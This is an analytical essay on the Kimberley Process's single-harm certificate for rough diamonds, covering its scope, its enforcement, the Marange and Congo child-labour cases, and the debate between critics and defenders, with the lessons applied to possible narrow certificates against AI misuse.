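# Certifying against one harm: the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds and the case of a narrow AI misuse certificate

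## How the Kimberley Process works and what it covers

The Kimberley Process is an agreement among governments to control the international trade in rough (uncut) diamonds. Its members, called participants, attach a government certificate to every shipment of rough diamonds they export and refuse shipments that arrive without one. The scheme began in January 2003 with the single aim of keeping rebel armies from paying for wars with diamonds. Its certificate is therefore a *single-harm certificate*, meaning that its *certification scope*, the list of harms its statement applies to, has one entry. The certificate gives no information about anything else that happened to the people who dug up the diamonds. People in the diamond trade have long disputed whether this limit is sensible or misleading, and anyone who wants to certify an AI system against a single misuse, such as help with biological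 weapons, has to settle the same question.

### Diamonds and war in the 1990s

A rebel army that controls diamond-bearing river beds can mine them with sieves and pans and carry the stones out in a bag. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA was earning as much as $700 million a year from rough diamonds by the mid-1990s. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) took most of the diamond-producing area in the east, made an estimated $125 million a year at its peak, and exchanged stones for money, weapons and drugs. Grant (2012) gathers these figures in *The Kimberley Process at ten* and cautions that diamonds did not cause either war, though they paid for the fighting to continue. Sierra Leone's war lasted almost eleven years and killed about 75,000 people. The government of neighbouring Liberia backed the RUF. The UN Security Council responded by imposing sanctions on diamonds from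 Angola (June 1998), Sierra Leone (July 2000) and Liberia (March 2001).

The sanctions leaked. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which brought the Kimberley scheme into EU law, contains the admission that they had neither kept conflict diamonds out of the legitimate trade nor ended the wars. A smuggler who gets a stone across a border can sell it as the neighbour's, so an embargo on one country depends on controls in all the others. The scheme's designers therefore had to cover every rough diamond in the world, as the KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) explains, because the controls cannot tell one kind of illicit stone from another. (The coalition is the body through which campaign groups take part in the scheme.)

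Campaigners pressed for something better. Global Witness published a report on UNITA's diamonds in December 1998, and Partnership Africa Canada published one on Sierra Leone in January 2000. Diamond companies and producing countries began to fear a consumer boycott. In May 2000 the South African government invited governments, industry and campaign groups to the old mining town of Kimberley. After more than a dozen meetings, they adopted the scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002. Under the scheme, which is not a treaty, each participant promises to write the common minimum standards into its own law, and that law binds traders.

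### What makes a stone a conflict diamond

The scheme's founding text, the core document, defines conflict diamonds as "rough diamonds used by rebel movements or their allies to finance conflict", where the conflict is "aimed at undermining legitimate governments". The Kimberley Process still gives this wording on its website, and each part of it limits what the scheme covers.

Under the Kimberley Process, only violence by rebels and their allies counts. Violence by a government army, a police unit or a mining company's guards does not count, however they behave, unless they are helping rebels. The word "allies" seems to include a state that sponsors rebels in another country, which is presumably how the definition covers Liberia's government.

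The definition also requires that the conflict be aimed at a legitimate government. Read literally, it would not cover two militias fighting each other for a valley, or a gang that extorts money from diggers and has no wider ambition. The core document neither defines "legitimate government" nor provides a test of legitimacy. The definition refers instead to resolutions of the UN Security Council and General Assembly, so in practice a good deal depends on what the UN has already said about a war.

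Whether a stone counts as a conflict diamond depends on what its sale pays for, regardless of how it was mined. If rebels force a man at gunpoint to dig and spend the proceeds on their war, his stones are conflict diamonds. If a soldier of the recognised government forces him to dig and keeps the money, the same stones from the same pit are not. The core document's preamble mentions human rights violations, but only those committed in the wars that conflict diamonds fuel. Abuses by states therefore fall outside the scope, and a meeting in New Delhi in December 2026 left the definition unchanged, according to *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* on the trade news site IDEX Online.

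### One parcel, from the mine to the polishing wheel

In Sierra Leone, a digger might find diamonds in a river bed and sell them to a buyer, who sells them to an exporter shipping to the Belgian trading centre of Antwerp. The core document requires the government to run "internal controls" designed to keep conflict diamonds out of its exports. According to the KP Civil Society Coalition, this means officials must be able to trace stones offered for export to where they were mined. The more specific measures, such as licensing diggers and dealers or legally requiring dealers to keep sales records for five years, are only recommended. The evidence at this end of the chain is paperwork, and informal diggers produce little of it.

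The exporter then takes the parcel to the government's exporting authority. Since 2015, an amendment printed with the scheme's core document (Kimberley Process, 2017) has required exporters to declare that the stones are not conflict diamonds before the authority may validate a certificate. Each participant decides what form the declaration takes. The stones go into a sealed, tamper-resistant container. The certificate is a forgery-resistant sheet with a unique number and an expiry date, and it records the exporter, the importer, the weight in carats and the value in US dollars. If all the stones come from one country, it also names that country. Every certificate must state that the stones have been "handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme, but the required text does not include the words "conflict-free".

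In Antwerp, EU law applies. The importer must present the container and the certificate together to a designated authority at the earliest opportunity. Officials may open every container or use a risk analysis to choose which ones to open, and they compare the contents with the details on the certificate. If the papers are in order and the seals unbroken, they confirm the import within ten working days. If not, they detain the shipment, though they may release it once someone corrects an honest mistake. Grant reports that the EU seized about $1.5 million worth of rough diamonds in this way between 2003 and 2006. For comparison, participants issued roughly 55,000 certificates in 2006 alone, for exports worth $35.7 billion.

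Officials in Antwerp cannot test the stones for Sierra Leonean origin. Researchers have worked on ways to tell where an individual diamond comes from, but according to the Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, there is no scientific consensus on the best method, so the scheme relies on administrative controls. The import check establishes that the parcel matches its certificate, but the certificate's accuracy depends on the office that issued it. The jewellery magazine JCK described a parcel that Antwerp's authorities seized because they suspected it came from the Central African Republic, whose diamonds were then under embargo. It had reached them through Dubai. The chairman of the Dubai Diamond Exchange replied that the parcel had entered Dubai from the Democratic Republic of Congo with a valid certificate that had raised no questions. Antwerp's authorities based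 their suspicion instead on the trader's history and the stones' resemblance to known Central African goods.

Suppose, though, that the Sierra Leonean parcel is genuine and passes. The trader in Antwerp sorts the stones and packs some of them with similar ones from Angola and Botswana, to sell to a cutting firm in India. This new "parcel of mixed origin" needs its own certificate. To get one in the EU, the exporter must show that the stones entered lawfully, which a member of an approved diamond traders' association may do by signing a declaration. The new certificate therefore relies on the earlier ones. But the core document requires a country of origin only for unmixed parcels, so the new certificate need not name Sierra Leone, Angola or Botswana. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, by IPIS, says trading hubs can issue such certificates without limit. IPIS is a research group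 in the civil society coalition and a sharp critic of the scheme, but the text of the core document supports it on this point. Parker (2025), in *More than 1.06bn carats of diamonds were traded through Dubai*, puts the trade at that hub at almost 179 million carats of rough and polished stones in 2024.

The parcel passes one more import check in India, and then the scheme's control ends. Its rules apply to diamonds that are unworked or "simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (bruting is the rough grinding that gives a stone its round outline), so a polished stone needs no Kimberley certificate to cross a border. IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) reports that India cuts and polishes more than 90 percent of the world's diamonds and imported about 106 million carats of rough in 2025. Between the cutter and the jeweller, the only assurance is the industry's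 own System of Warranties, under which each seller writes on the invoice that the diamonds are conflict free, based on personal knowledge or the previous seller's written assurance. The Kimberley Process endorses that system but does not run it, and it does not certify jewellers.

### Who decides

The scheme had 60 participants representing 86 countries in December 2026 (IANS, *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility*, 2026). The EU and its member states count as one participant. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with each other, and this rule is the scheme's main means of enforcement. Joining is voluntary, but since every major producer and importer belongs, a country that stays out or is suspended has almost nowhere to sell its rough diamonds legally.

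Participants make decisions by consensus at a yearly plenary meeting, and the chair rotates among countries (India in 2026, Ghana in 2027). As Grant notes, consensus gives each participant an effective veto. Changes to the core document, including its definition of conflict diamonds, also require consensus. A participant suspected of serious breaches must consent before it can be investigated. Industry and civil society take part as observers without a vote. The World Diamond Council represents the trade, and the KP Civil Society Coalition represents campaign groups. Both sit in working groups and send members on the review visits that check each country's controls, usually alongside officials from three other governments.

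A war that fits the definition becomes a conflict diamond case only when the participants agree that it is one. By IPIS's count, they have done so twice.

In Côte d'Ivoire, rebels called the Forces Nouvelles held all the diamond areas after an attempted coup in 2002. The government banned exports, the Security Council added an embargo in December 2005, and UN investigators valued production at up to $23 million a year. In the Central African Republic, a rebel coalition called the Seleka overthrew the government in 2013. Participants suspended the country's exports, then from 2016 allowed them from districts that met four conditions, including government control and the absence of rebel interference. They lifted the embargo in November 2024, and no country's diamonds are now classed as conflict diamonds. According to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central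 African Republic*, armed groups were still exploiting part of that country's diamond sector when the embargo was lifted, and UN and campaigners' reports on security in the mining areas received little attention in the debate.

Participants can also act against a country with poor controls even if it has no rebellion. In 2004 they removed the Republic of Congo from the scheme after a review mission found it exporting far more diamonds than it mined or legally imported, and they readmitted it in 2007. The concern was that conflict diamonds from elsewhere could enter the trade under Congolese papers, so this wider power still addresses the one harm the scheme covers.

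### Four ways to neglect a harm

The complaint that a single-harm certificate "neglects other harms" can mean several different things, and people on both sides tend to run them together.

*Crowding out* means that action on one harm reduces the attention, money or political support that others get. For example, a minister might turn away campaigners against child labour in the mines because the government has already "dealt with" diamonds. To establish crowding out, one has to show that the campaigners would have got further without the scheme.

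Buyers, companies or officials *over-read* a certificate when they believe it covers more than it does. A shopper who hears that a diamond is certified and concludes that nobody suffered in its mining has over-read the certificate, even if no effort is misdirected as a result. Surveys and experiments can test for over-reading fairly directly.

*Displacement* occurs when controlling one harm pushes the harmful activity into another form or place, where it does other damage. IPIS reports something similar from the Central African Republic, where many small-scale miners switched from diamonds to gold during the embargo. Gold was not under sanctions and became a growing source of money for the conflict.

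But a harm outside the scope may go neglected without any crowding out, because nobody would have dealt with it anyway. If no government in 2002 was prepared to act against forced labour in diamond mines, then leaving it out of the certificate failed to help the labourers but did not make them worse off. Such an omission looks the same as crowding out, since both leave a certificate for one harm and nothing for the rest, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the certificate. The difference matters because crowding out is a reason to doubt the narrow certificate itself, whereas omission is a reason to add something beside it.

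The same distinctions apply to a *misuse certificate* for AI, meaning a statement by an outside body that an AI model or developer meets a standard against one named misuse. The term covers possible schemes as well as existing checks that resemble them. Such a standard would typically limit *uplift*, the ability to do harm that an AI system gives someone beyond what they could do with other available tools. A model might pass a biological weapons standard because it adds nothing to what a determined person could find in a library, but the certificate would not show whether the model helps someone plan a fraud.

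## The case that a single-harm certificate misleads

In a 2016 statement, Human Rights Watch credited the Kimberley Process with "important progress" in curbing the trade in conflict diamonds. But it also wrote that the scheme had damaged its own long-term credibility and relevance by focusing only on rebels and refusing to build human rights protections into its standards. The organisation asked participants to address all abuses connected with diamond production, whether governments, rebel armies or private companies commit them.

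The organisation also criticised the scheme's enforcement. It found little independent monitoring of participants and few penalties, and it objected that the consensus rule protects governments that break the rules. For all these reasons it did not intend to join "in any capacity", though it supported groups trying to reform the scheme from inside. It still hoped that buyers could one day rely on the scheme to keep out stones from places of grave abuse, so in 2016 it wanted participants to widen the certificate rather than scrap it.

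Human Rights Watch took a harder line in 2020, when it assessed 15 jewellery companies. It called the definition of conflict diamonds a "glaring loophole" that lets stones from abusive mines in Zimbabwe and Angola reach the world market with valid certificates, and it judged the scheme increasingly dysfunctional. It now mainly demanded laws requiring companies to carry out *due diligence*, a continuing duty to find, prevent and report harms along their supply chains. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has set out five steps for companies that buy minerals: keep records of who handled the goods, identify risks, respond to them, submit to an outside audit and publish the results. A Kimberley certificate states only whether one parcel passes a test for one harm, whereas due diligence is ongoing and covers any serious harm the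 company finds.

Human Rights Watch has since applied the argument to gold. *UK Trial Challenges Gold Industry's 'Responsible Gold' Certification* (2026) concerns a High Court case in London brought by the families of two 23-year-old Tanzanian men who died of gunshot wounds at a Canadian-owned mine in 2019. The example of gold suggests that covering more harms is not enough. The London Bullion Market Association's standard for refiners covers a wide range of human rights, environmental and money-laundering risks, but in 2020 Human Rights Watch faulted it mainly for weak checks and thin disclosure. A certificate can mislead because its scope is narrow or because nobody verifies it properly, and Kimberley's critics accuse the scheme of both.

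### Marange

In June 2006, villagers found diamonds in Marange, a poor, dry district of eastern Zimbabwe. The ruling party, ZANU-PF, in effect declared the fields open to anyone, then sent in the police that November. Police teams killed, tortured and beat diggers, but the rush went on, and by October 2008 more than 35,000 people were mining or buying stones there.

On 27 October 2008 the army moved into the Marange diamond fields. Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* (June 2009), which draws on interviews with more than 100 people, gives the fullest account of what followed. Over three weeks soldiers fired on miners at work and on people in their villages, killing more than 200. Between 1 and 12 November, the hospital morgue in Mutare, the nearest city, took in 107 bodies from Marange, many with visible bullet wounds. Army units then rotated through the fields so that each could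 profit. Soldiers pressed villagers into digging syndicates, often by force. Children described carrying ore for up to 11 hours a day without pay, and a local lawyer estimated that as many as 300 children were still working for soldiers.

No rebels were involved, so Marange's diamonds were not conflict diamonds under the Kimberley definition. Human Rights Watch accepted that the abuses had not occurred in an armed conflict, but argued that they were as serious as those the scheme was designed to address. It also argued that participants had read the scheme's mandate too narrowly, because human rights were implicit in it. It asked them to suspend Zimbabwe and to class Marange's diamonds as conflict diamonds.

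The participants did neither of these things, but they did act. In July 2009 a review mission went to Zimbabwe. It found abuses by the armed forces, pervasive smuggling and a failure to meet the scheme's minimum requirements, and it recommended suspension. That November, at Swakopmund in Namibia, the participants instead agreed a "Joint Work Plan" with the Zimbabwean government. Under the Kimberley Process (2009) decision, no Marange shipment could leave the country until a special monitor had certified it. The plan also committed the government to withdraw the army in phases, though without a timetable. (Human Rights Watch (2011) dates the halt in exports from June 2009, some months before this formal decision.)

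A notice that JCK carried gave "serious non-compliance" with the minimum requirements as the ground for these measures. A soldier who smuggles diamonds into Mozambique defeats a country's internal controls whichever side he fights on. The European Commission (2009) mentioned reports of violence and human rights violations alongside the non-compliance. JCK's *Human Rights and the Kimberley Process*, a trade journalist's commentary on the dispute, concludes that by banning Marange diamonds the scheme had "unofficially" made human rights part of compliance. This is partly right, because military control of the fields led to both the smuggling and the forced labour, so pressure to end one was also pressure to end the other. But no rule obliged the participants to keep exports closed once the controls looked adequate and only the abuses remained.

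In early June 2010 the monitor, Abbey Chikane, a South African who had been the scheme's first chairman, reported that Zimbabwe met the basic requirements and that Marange's diamonds qualified as conflict-free. He advised letting the army withdraw slowly. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*, published the same month, found that the killings had subsided but soldiers still held most of the fields. A community leader had received at least ten reports in the first week of April of soldiers forcing people to dig or assaulting those who refused. One woman said that three different groups of soldiers had made her dig in February alone.

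Local people who tried to give the monitor such evidence took a risk. Farai Maguwu, who ran a research centre in Mutare and belonged to the scheme's own civil society coalition, briefed Chikane on the abuses on 25 May. Two days later police and intelligence officers raided his centre. Police then beat and detained his relatives, and he gave himself up on 3 June. Human Rights Watch noted that by 11 June neither Chikane nor the European Union official who led the scheme's monitoring group had spoken publicly on his behalf.

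A plenary in Jerusalem that November ended without agreement on Marange. In June 2011 the scheme's Congolese chair, Mathieu Yamba, approved exports anyway. According to JCK, the US State Department replied that his text "did not attract consensus" and that exports should wait. Human Rights Watch objected that the decision did not provide for monitoring human rights abuses. In November 2011 a plenary in Kinshasa reached agreement, and two companies were allowed to export at once. The president of the World Diamond Council welcomed "a real milestone", Diamond World reported. Campaigners in the civil society coalition protested, in a statement that Global Witness published, that the deal had cut any meaningful link between exports and the 2009 reforms, which had included demilitarisation and legal small-scale mining.

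The violence continued after the ban ended. In May 2018 Human Rights Watch published a joint article with Maguwu about a recent protest in Marange over diamond revenue. Residents said that security forces had beaten women with batons and fired tear gas, and that three children had been hospitalized. Private guards working for the state-owned Zimbabwe Consolidated Diamond Company were also attacking men they caught digging. One miner said that guards had handcuffed him and his companions, set dogs on them and watched for 10 to 15 minutes. The 2020 report by Human Rights Watch describes more such attacks through 2019, some of them fatal.

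The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *Real Care is Rare* (2019) gives an estimate of around 40 deaths a year among illegal diggers in the Marange area. The coalition thought that violence by state forces had declined by then and that company guards were more often responsible. It also noted that the company had held two conferences on security and had reportedly sought human rights training for its guards. Zimbabwe as a whole exported more than 2.5 million carats of certified diamonds in 2017, worth $170 million. All the certificates could have been accurate, because no rebel army was profiting from the stones.

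Marange is the best-documented case, but the coalition describes others. In Angola, videos of private guards torturing diggers surfaced in 2014 and 2016, and in the autumn of 2018 security forces reportedly used mass violence to drive thousands of Congolese diggers back across the border. Angola's diamond exports, which averaged more than $1 billion a year, barely changed.

### Child labour in Congo

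In Zimbabwe and Angola, armed men committed the abuses, and a modest change of wording might bring them within the definition. Child labour is further from the scheme's original purpose. In September 2016, researchers from Swedwatch, a Swedish group that investigates companies' business abroad, visited four small-scale diamond mines in the Kasai and Kasai Central provinces of the Democratic Republic of Congo. They interviewed 49 people, including miners, teachers, parents, doctors, traders and officials. Only one, a government representative, denied that children worked in the mines.

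Boys often start work at about 10, to pay for food and school. At around 14 the work becomes heavier, and many leave school to dig full time. Interviewees said that forced marriage was common for girls from the age of 12. Sjöström, Brattström and Ström (2016) conclude in *Childhood lost* that the number of children working in Congo's diamond mines is probably in the thousands. For safety reasons they interviewed teenagers and adults instead of young children, and four sites are too few to establish a national total. Their figure relies on a larger 2014 survey, in which a local organisation interviewed more than 2,300 young people at diamond and gold mines in part of the two provinces and concluded that over 8,000 children were working there.

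This is good evidence that child labour is common in the places the researchers visited, and child labour is outside the scope of a Kimberley certificate. Swedwatch went further and argued that the scheme "obscures" the real human rights problems of the trade. Its best support for this is the Kimberley Process's announcement that 99.9 percent of the world's diamonds no longer came from countries in conflict. Alan Martin of Partnership Africa Canada told the researchers that the figure was "completely ridiculous", because it depended on an outdated definition.

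Production figures from Sjöström and colleagues help illustrate how much the definition matters. Congo mined 16 million of the world's 127.4 million carats in 2015, and small-scale diggers did about 70 percent of the country's diamond mining. If that share holds by weight, and if children helped to dig only one in ten of those carats, those stones would make up almost 0.9 percent of world production, about nine times the 0.1 percent that the official figure leaves for conflict diamonds. The one-in-ten assumption is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the true share. But it shows how a statement can be correct about conflict diamonds and still give a poor idea of how many diamonds come from abusive mines.

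The Swedish findings suggest that the certificate omits child labour, not that it crowds out efforts against it. The children were in the mines because their families were poor and schools charged fees. Swedwatch's evidence on jewellers is also thin, because only two of the seven Swedish companies it approached completed its questionnaire.

### Why two founders left

Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada, whose reports started the campaign against conflict diamonds, helped set up the scheme, and both have since left it.

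Global Witness resigned as an observer in 2011, soon after the Kinshasa decision. Charmian Gooch, one of its founders, said that the scheme had not dealt with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, had taken no serious action over years of open rule-breaking by Venezuela, and would not stop diamonds from fuelling corruption and violence in Zimbabwe. She called the scheme "an accomplice to diamond laundering", meaning that traders could mix dirty stones with clean ones and sell them all under the same assurance. The group wanted governments to put supply-chain standards into law instead, with independent audits and public reporting by companies.

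Partnership Africa Canada, by then called IMPACT, also left the Kimberley Process on 14 December 2017, after a year of reform talks had produced little. IMPACT's *Founding civil society member announces it is leaving Kimberley Process* (2017) quotes its director, Joanne Lebert, telling the participants that "consumers are being sold something that is not real". Lebert mainly objected that governments' internal controls could not show where stones came from. IMPACT also objected to the definition of conflict diamonds and to what it called a growing tolerance for personal attacks on campaigners within the scheme. A longer IMPACT paper from the same month, *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds*, claims, without giving figures, that the definition now misses most of the diamonds that pay for violence, because governments, private military companies and others use them for their own interests.

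Much of this criticism is about how badly the certificate was run. If the Kimberley Process had tracked every stone and punished every breach, it would have passed two of Gooch's tests, since Côte d'Ivoire's diamonds met the definition and Venezuela was breaking existing rules. Lebert's complaint about tracing would no longer apply either. But the scheme would still have failed the test on Zimbabwe, and IMPACT's complaint about the definition would still apply. A supporter of single-harm certificates could therefore accept most of what the two groups said and reply that the Kimberley Process needed better enforcement.

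That reply is harder to make about the Central African Republic. In 2009 and 2010 armed groups there were already preying on diamond mines, but they were not yet fighting to overthrow the government, so participants in the scheme concluded that it had no mandate to intervene. Some of these groups later joined the Seleka coalition, whose seizure of power set off a brutal sectarian war. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition argues that this reading of the mandate made the scheme less able to prevent conflict. If so, the narrow scope delayed action even on the one harm the scheme was set up to stop, because the conditions for a rebellion build up before anyone declares one. Nobody can show that an earlier embargo would have averted the war, and smugglers might well have evaded it. Still, this may be the most damaging argument against such a narrow scope, because it rests on the scheme's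 own purpose.

### From omission to crowding out

In its statement and 2020 report, Human Rights Watch documented abuses, showed that the Kimberley Process does not cover them, and argued that people should stop trusting the certificate as a safeguard. It did not claim that governments would have dealt with Marange sooner without the scheme. Marange would be a poor example of that, since the scheme gave outsiders a way to hold up the army's exports for roughly two years.

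Some critics also say that the certificate leads people to think better of the trade than they should. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition wrote in 2019 that by certifying stones from violent places as conflict free, the scheme may help to "whitewash" them for unwitting buyers. This criticism assumes that buyers read more into the certificate than it covers, so it is only as strong as the evidence on what buyers believe. IMPACT's phrase "false confidence" is broader because it also covers buyers who understand the definition of a conflict diamond but wrongly trust that officials have applied it.

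The most direct claim that the scheme holds back other action is in a joint statement of 14 November 2025, which IPIS published with IMPACT, the civil society coalition and the Congolese organisation CENADEP. They were responding to several proposals to copy the Kimberley model for gold and for the minerals used in electronics. The signatories advise against copying it, arguing that the scheme "does more to conceal problems than to resolve them".

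They attribute the concealment to incentives. A government that issues certificates wants other countries to accept them. Reporting smugglers or violent guards in its mining areas would cast doubt on those certificates and put its exports at risk, so it tends to play such problems down. Confidentiality rules make this easier. Under due diligence, by contrast, companies are expected to find risks and can report them without automatically losing the right to trade. The argument is persuasive, but it applies to any yes-or-no certificate issued by the seller's own government, and one that also covered child labour and police violence would give officials more to hide.

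The signatories' example of Russia depends much more on scope. Russia has used diamond revenue to help pay for its war against Ukraine's legitimate government, yet the stones still qualify for "conflict-free" certificates because a state is waging the war. The signatories call this greenwashing and say that the trade widely uses the certificate as an ethical seal of approval. Bin Sulayem, writing as the scheme's 2025 chair in *Indispensable integrity*, rejects such criticism and calls the scheme's state-backed structure an indispensable framework.

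IPIS and the other signatories write that the scheme has "deflected attention from its weaknesses" and discouraged the diamond sector from engaging seriously with the due diligence methods developed for other minerals. On this account, the certificate crowds out a better remedy in the same trade. In 2020 Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, had made a simpler complaint, that participants spent most of their time and energy on procedural matters. He also thought the scheme had a "huge unexploited potential", since it brings every diamond country together with industry and campaigners.

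Human Rights Watch (2018) once made a claim of this type, in a joint call with Amnesty International, the Enough Project, Global Witness and IMPACT. The five groups said they were concerned that companies were using certain efforts to "distract" from progress across the whole industry, but they were referring to responsible-sourcing programmes run by large companies. Their complaint about the Kimberley Process was that it was secretive and had failed to reform. In 2020 Human Rights Watch described a more concrete way that certificates could displace other protection. Several governments were planning or debating laws that would exempt members of industry certification schemes from due diligence obligations or penalties. The examples were again industry schemes, the Responsible Jewellery Council and the London Bullion Market Association.

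Some facts in the 2020 report fit the idea that the Kimberley certificate held due diligence back. The European Union's mineral regulation, which took effect in January 2021, makes the OECD's guidance compulsory for importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, but not for importers of diamonds. When the Responsible Jewellery Council aligned its code with that guidance in 2019, it required diamond companies to comply regardless of their efforts under the Kimberley Process. Diamond companies and trade groups then pushed for and got an extra year, during which auditors would not check whether the companies had identified and addressed human rights risks. The companies may have thought that their Kimberley paperwork was enough. They may equally have wanted to avoid the cost, as traders with no certificate might have done, and the critics' evidence doesn't show which.

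## The case for certifying one harm at a time

Defenders of the Kimberley Process see its certificate as a base for company due diligence, and they doubt that governments would have agreed on a broader one. Bin Sulayem gave the fullest recent version of this view in a December 2025 essay, replying to campaign groups that had advised against copying the scheme.

Most defenders of the narrow certificate have a stake in it. Bin Sulayem chaired the Kimberley Process and runs the Dubai Multi Commodities Centre, the trade zone that houses the city's diamond exchange. In *Beyond consensus*, he offers the Emirati Kimberley office as a model for other countries and argues that accurate valuation requires a presence in hubs such as Dubai. A certificate that covered conditions in the mines would require tracing stones back to them, which would be awkward for a city that trades in mixed parcels. The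 World Diamond Council represents the trade, and its current president, Ronnie VanderLinden, told participants in May 2026 that "we are here to support confidence in natural diamonds", according to JCK's *WDC President*. These interests are a good reason to check the defenders' facts, but their arguments still deserve an answer.

### Judging the scheme by its purpose

Bin Sulayem mainly argues that the scheme has achieved the one purpose governments gave it. He cites a fall in conflict diamonds from 4–15 percent of the market to under 1 percent, though these figures alone do not show that the scheme caused the fall. If the scheme was never meant to prevent other abuses, critics should not count them as its failures.

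The history largely supports him on the scheme's original purpose. Alan Eastham, who represented the United States in the negotiations of 2001 and 2002, described them in an interview published by ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. Campaigners wanted the scheme to cover diamonds used for bribes and off-the-books payments, and the industry refused. Eastham said the negotiators were dealing with diamonds and conflict, "not all the ills of the world". They also wanted to protect the legitimate trade for the people who lived by it, above all in Botswana, where a consumer boycott could have wrecked the economy.

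Bone (2012), in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, gives the view from De Beers, the diamond company where he was director of international relations. He notes that laws against smuggling and human rights abuses existed long before the scheme, and argues that governments should enforce them whoever commits the abuse. But he disagreed with participants who thought human rights were outside the scheme's scope. The scheme had grown largely out of atrocities in African wars, so the World Diamond Council supported adding human rights wording.

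The argument from purpose is sound as a rule for assigning blame. A customs officer in Antwerp is not responsible for child labour in Kasai. But it does not settle whether the purpose was well chosen or should stay the same after more than twenty years. M'zée Fula Ngenge of the African Diamond Council told the trade news site Rough & Polished that defenders avoid the substance of the criticism when they call it a misunderstanding of the scheme's purpose.

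Bin Sulayem himself goes beyond the narrow purpose by recommending the scheme as a model for cobalt, lithium and coltan, whose supply chains he describes as plagued by human rights abuses. He adds that participants should strengthen the definition first, which amounts to admitting that the original purpose is too narrow for those minerals.

Edward Asscher, then president of the World Diamond Council, made the argument more carefully in *Recognizing the Strength of the Kimberley Process but Also Its Limitations* (2021), a response to Farai Maguwu's article about continuing abuse in Marange. He did not dispute Maguwu's facts, but objected that the magazine's editors, who had accused the scheme of greenwashing, credited it with powers it lacked. He then told the industry not to rely on the certificate alone, because it can establish only that a stone has no link to civil conflict as the scheme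 defines it. His position is consistent, but it commits the trade to describing the certificate just as narrowly to buyers.

### A question governments could agree on

Another argument is that a narrow test is more practical. Officials need a test they can apply to a parcel of diamonds, and governments that distrust each other will accept only a rule whose results they can predict. A yes-or-no question about rebel finance meets both requirements better than a general inquiry into how miners live. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that VanderLinden appealed to the same idea in New Delhi in November 2026, when he asked for a definition that governments could apply and the trade could put into practice.

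According to Eastham, the diamond trade's thin margins limited what negotiators could demand. A dealer who sorts and mixes stones might make two percent on a sale. Having to record origin at every transaction would probably have ruined the weaker firms, and the industry, he said, "never let us forget it". So the negotiators put the control at international borders instead.

*The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (Haufler 2009) offers the best-known explanation of why the parties reached a deal quickly. A few companies dominated the diamond industry, so agreement among a small number of people could commit most of the trade. Norms about how companies should behave and norms about when outsiders should intervene in civil wars were also developing at the time, and they supported each other.

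Wright (2012), who led the British delegation, writes in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* that almost two-thirds of the world's diamonds passed through De Beers' London office. World Diamond Council officers negotiated for the industry, while De Beers' people sat in the second row and settled matters during the breaks. Companies feared a consumer backlash, governments feared for a trade worth $50 billion a year, and campaigners saw a chance to shape the outcome. Even *Paddles for Kimberley* (2010), a paper by critics who wanted to reform the scheme's decision-making, accepts that the consensus rule was important at the start because the scheme needed every major diamond country.

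It is unclear how much of this success was due to the narrow scope. Haufler explains it mainly by the structure of the industry and the norms of the time, and a broader agreement might have been possible with the same few companies. The best evidence that narrowness helped is Eastham's recollection that the industry would not accept rules on corruption. Governments also probably found it easier to condemn rebels than to let others inspect their own police and soldiers.

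Limiting the certificate to one harm matters less at the border than the defenders suggest. The officer in Antwerp only compares a parcel with its certificate, and he could do the same if the certificate also covered forced labour. The extra work would fall on the exporting government. To rule out rebel finance, it mainly has to know which districts rebels control and keep stones from those districts out of its exports. Certifying against forced labour as well would require it to inspect individual mines and, in a place like Marange, to report on its own army.

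Some governments can't manage even the simpler task of certifying against one harm. Haufler thought state-run border controls could be the scheme's strength, but warned that weak governments were undermining them. A brief by Umweltbundesamt (2015), the German environment agency, cites her work on forged certificates in countries with insecure borders. This weakness is a reason not to ask such governments to certify anything harder, and also a reason to doubt the certificates they already issue.

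Haufler and Wright both doubt that the Kimberley Process would transfer easily to other trades. Haufler points to how unusual the diamond market is. Wright says the industry accepted so much oversight only because people who knew its "opaque and quirky" habits had designed the rules to fit those habits.

### Poor miners and reluctant governments

A wider certificate might also hurt the people it was meant to protect. Small-scale diggers rarely have the records to prove decent working conditions, and a buyer facing a stricter test may find it cheaper to drop them than to help them meet it. They would then lose their legal market and sell to smugglers. Bin Sulayem similarly defends the end of the Central African embargo as a choice of monitored legal trade over unregulated smuggling.

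Human Rights Watch provides some of the best evidence for this worry. It found in 2020 that many jewellers exclude small-scale mines from their supply chains. The British jeweller Boodles did its first human rights risk assessment in 2018 and decided to stop sourcing from five countries. Evidence from gold mining suggests that few small mines would pass a demanding test. The Fairmined standard covers labour rights, the environment and other issues, and a mine needs considerable resources to meet it. Fairmined-certified mines sold 412 kilograms of gold in 2019, about 0.0124 percent of world mine production.

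The World Diamond Council, however, has argued that the narrow definition threatens poor producers. Asscher (2022), in *Address to ECOSOC Meeting*, told a United Nations audience that the industry could split into two tiers, with producers who met consumers' expectations gaining market share and those who struggled to meet them losing it. He wanted the scheme to cover violations of labour and social rights so that it would "not leave any stakeholder behind". Parker (2025), in *WDC president calls for decision to be made on modernised definition*, reports that Asscher's successor, Feriel Zerouki, said in November 2025 that a wider definition would extend protection to 1.5 million small-scale miners and that all the African producers supported the draft.

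Whether a wider test would exclude poor miners depends on what it covers. Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*, describes a draft that added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. (Parker's report from the previous week also listed abuses by state forces, forced labour, child labour and corruption, but JCK's later account matches the shorter list.) A rule against diamonds from a militia's territory requires no more paperwork from a digger than the present rule on rebels. The risk of exclusion comes mainly from tests of working conditions, because each mine has to prove that it meets them.

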